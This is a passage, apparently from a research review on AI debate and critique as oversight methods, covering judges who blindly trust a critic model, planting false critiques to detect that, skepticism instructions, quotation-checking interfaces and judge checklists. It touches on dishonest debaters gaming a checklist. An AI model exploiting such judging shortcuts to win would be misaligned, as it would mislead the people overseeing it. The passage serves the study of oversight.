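Still, the method carries over easily to human judges, for whom the critic's opinion is a cue like any other. The overall score does not reveal a judge who always believes the critic, just as it did not reveal blind trust in GPT-4 in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. Researchers can find such a judge by separating the cases where the critic was right from those where it was wrong, because the judge will get every case right in the first group and every case wrong in the second. They could also plant a few false critiques among the genuine ones, which reverses the cue.

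A skeptical judge still has to check the answers. Elasky and colleagues at first used instructions that encouraged skepticism, and one judge then rejected many more correct answers without catching many more wrong ones. People who have taken lie-detection courses make a similar mistake.

Judges who cannot see the story have fewer ways to check claims than judges who can read a program. They can still ask whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it, and the interface can also help. In the New York study, the screen listed quotations in the order they appear in the story, so a judge could verify a claim that one event came before another. A claim of this kind decided the verdict in the debate about *The Cool War*.

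Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that makes them assess the evidence, the logic and the responses to counterarguments before they decide. The idea comes from research on courts, where checklists have reduced differences between judges' decisions. But judges who use the same checklist can agree with one another and still be wrong, and a question such as "did the debater answer every objection?" could become a shortcut if honest debaters happen to answer more often. A checklist therefore needs the same late test as any other training, with new judges who have never used it and cases in which the wrong side does best on the checklist.
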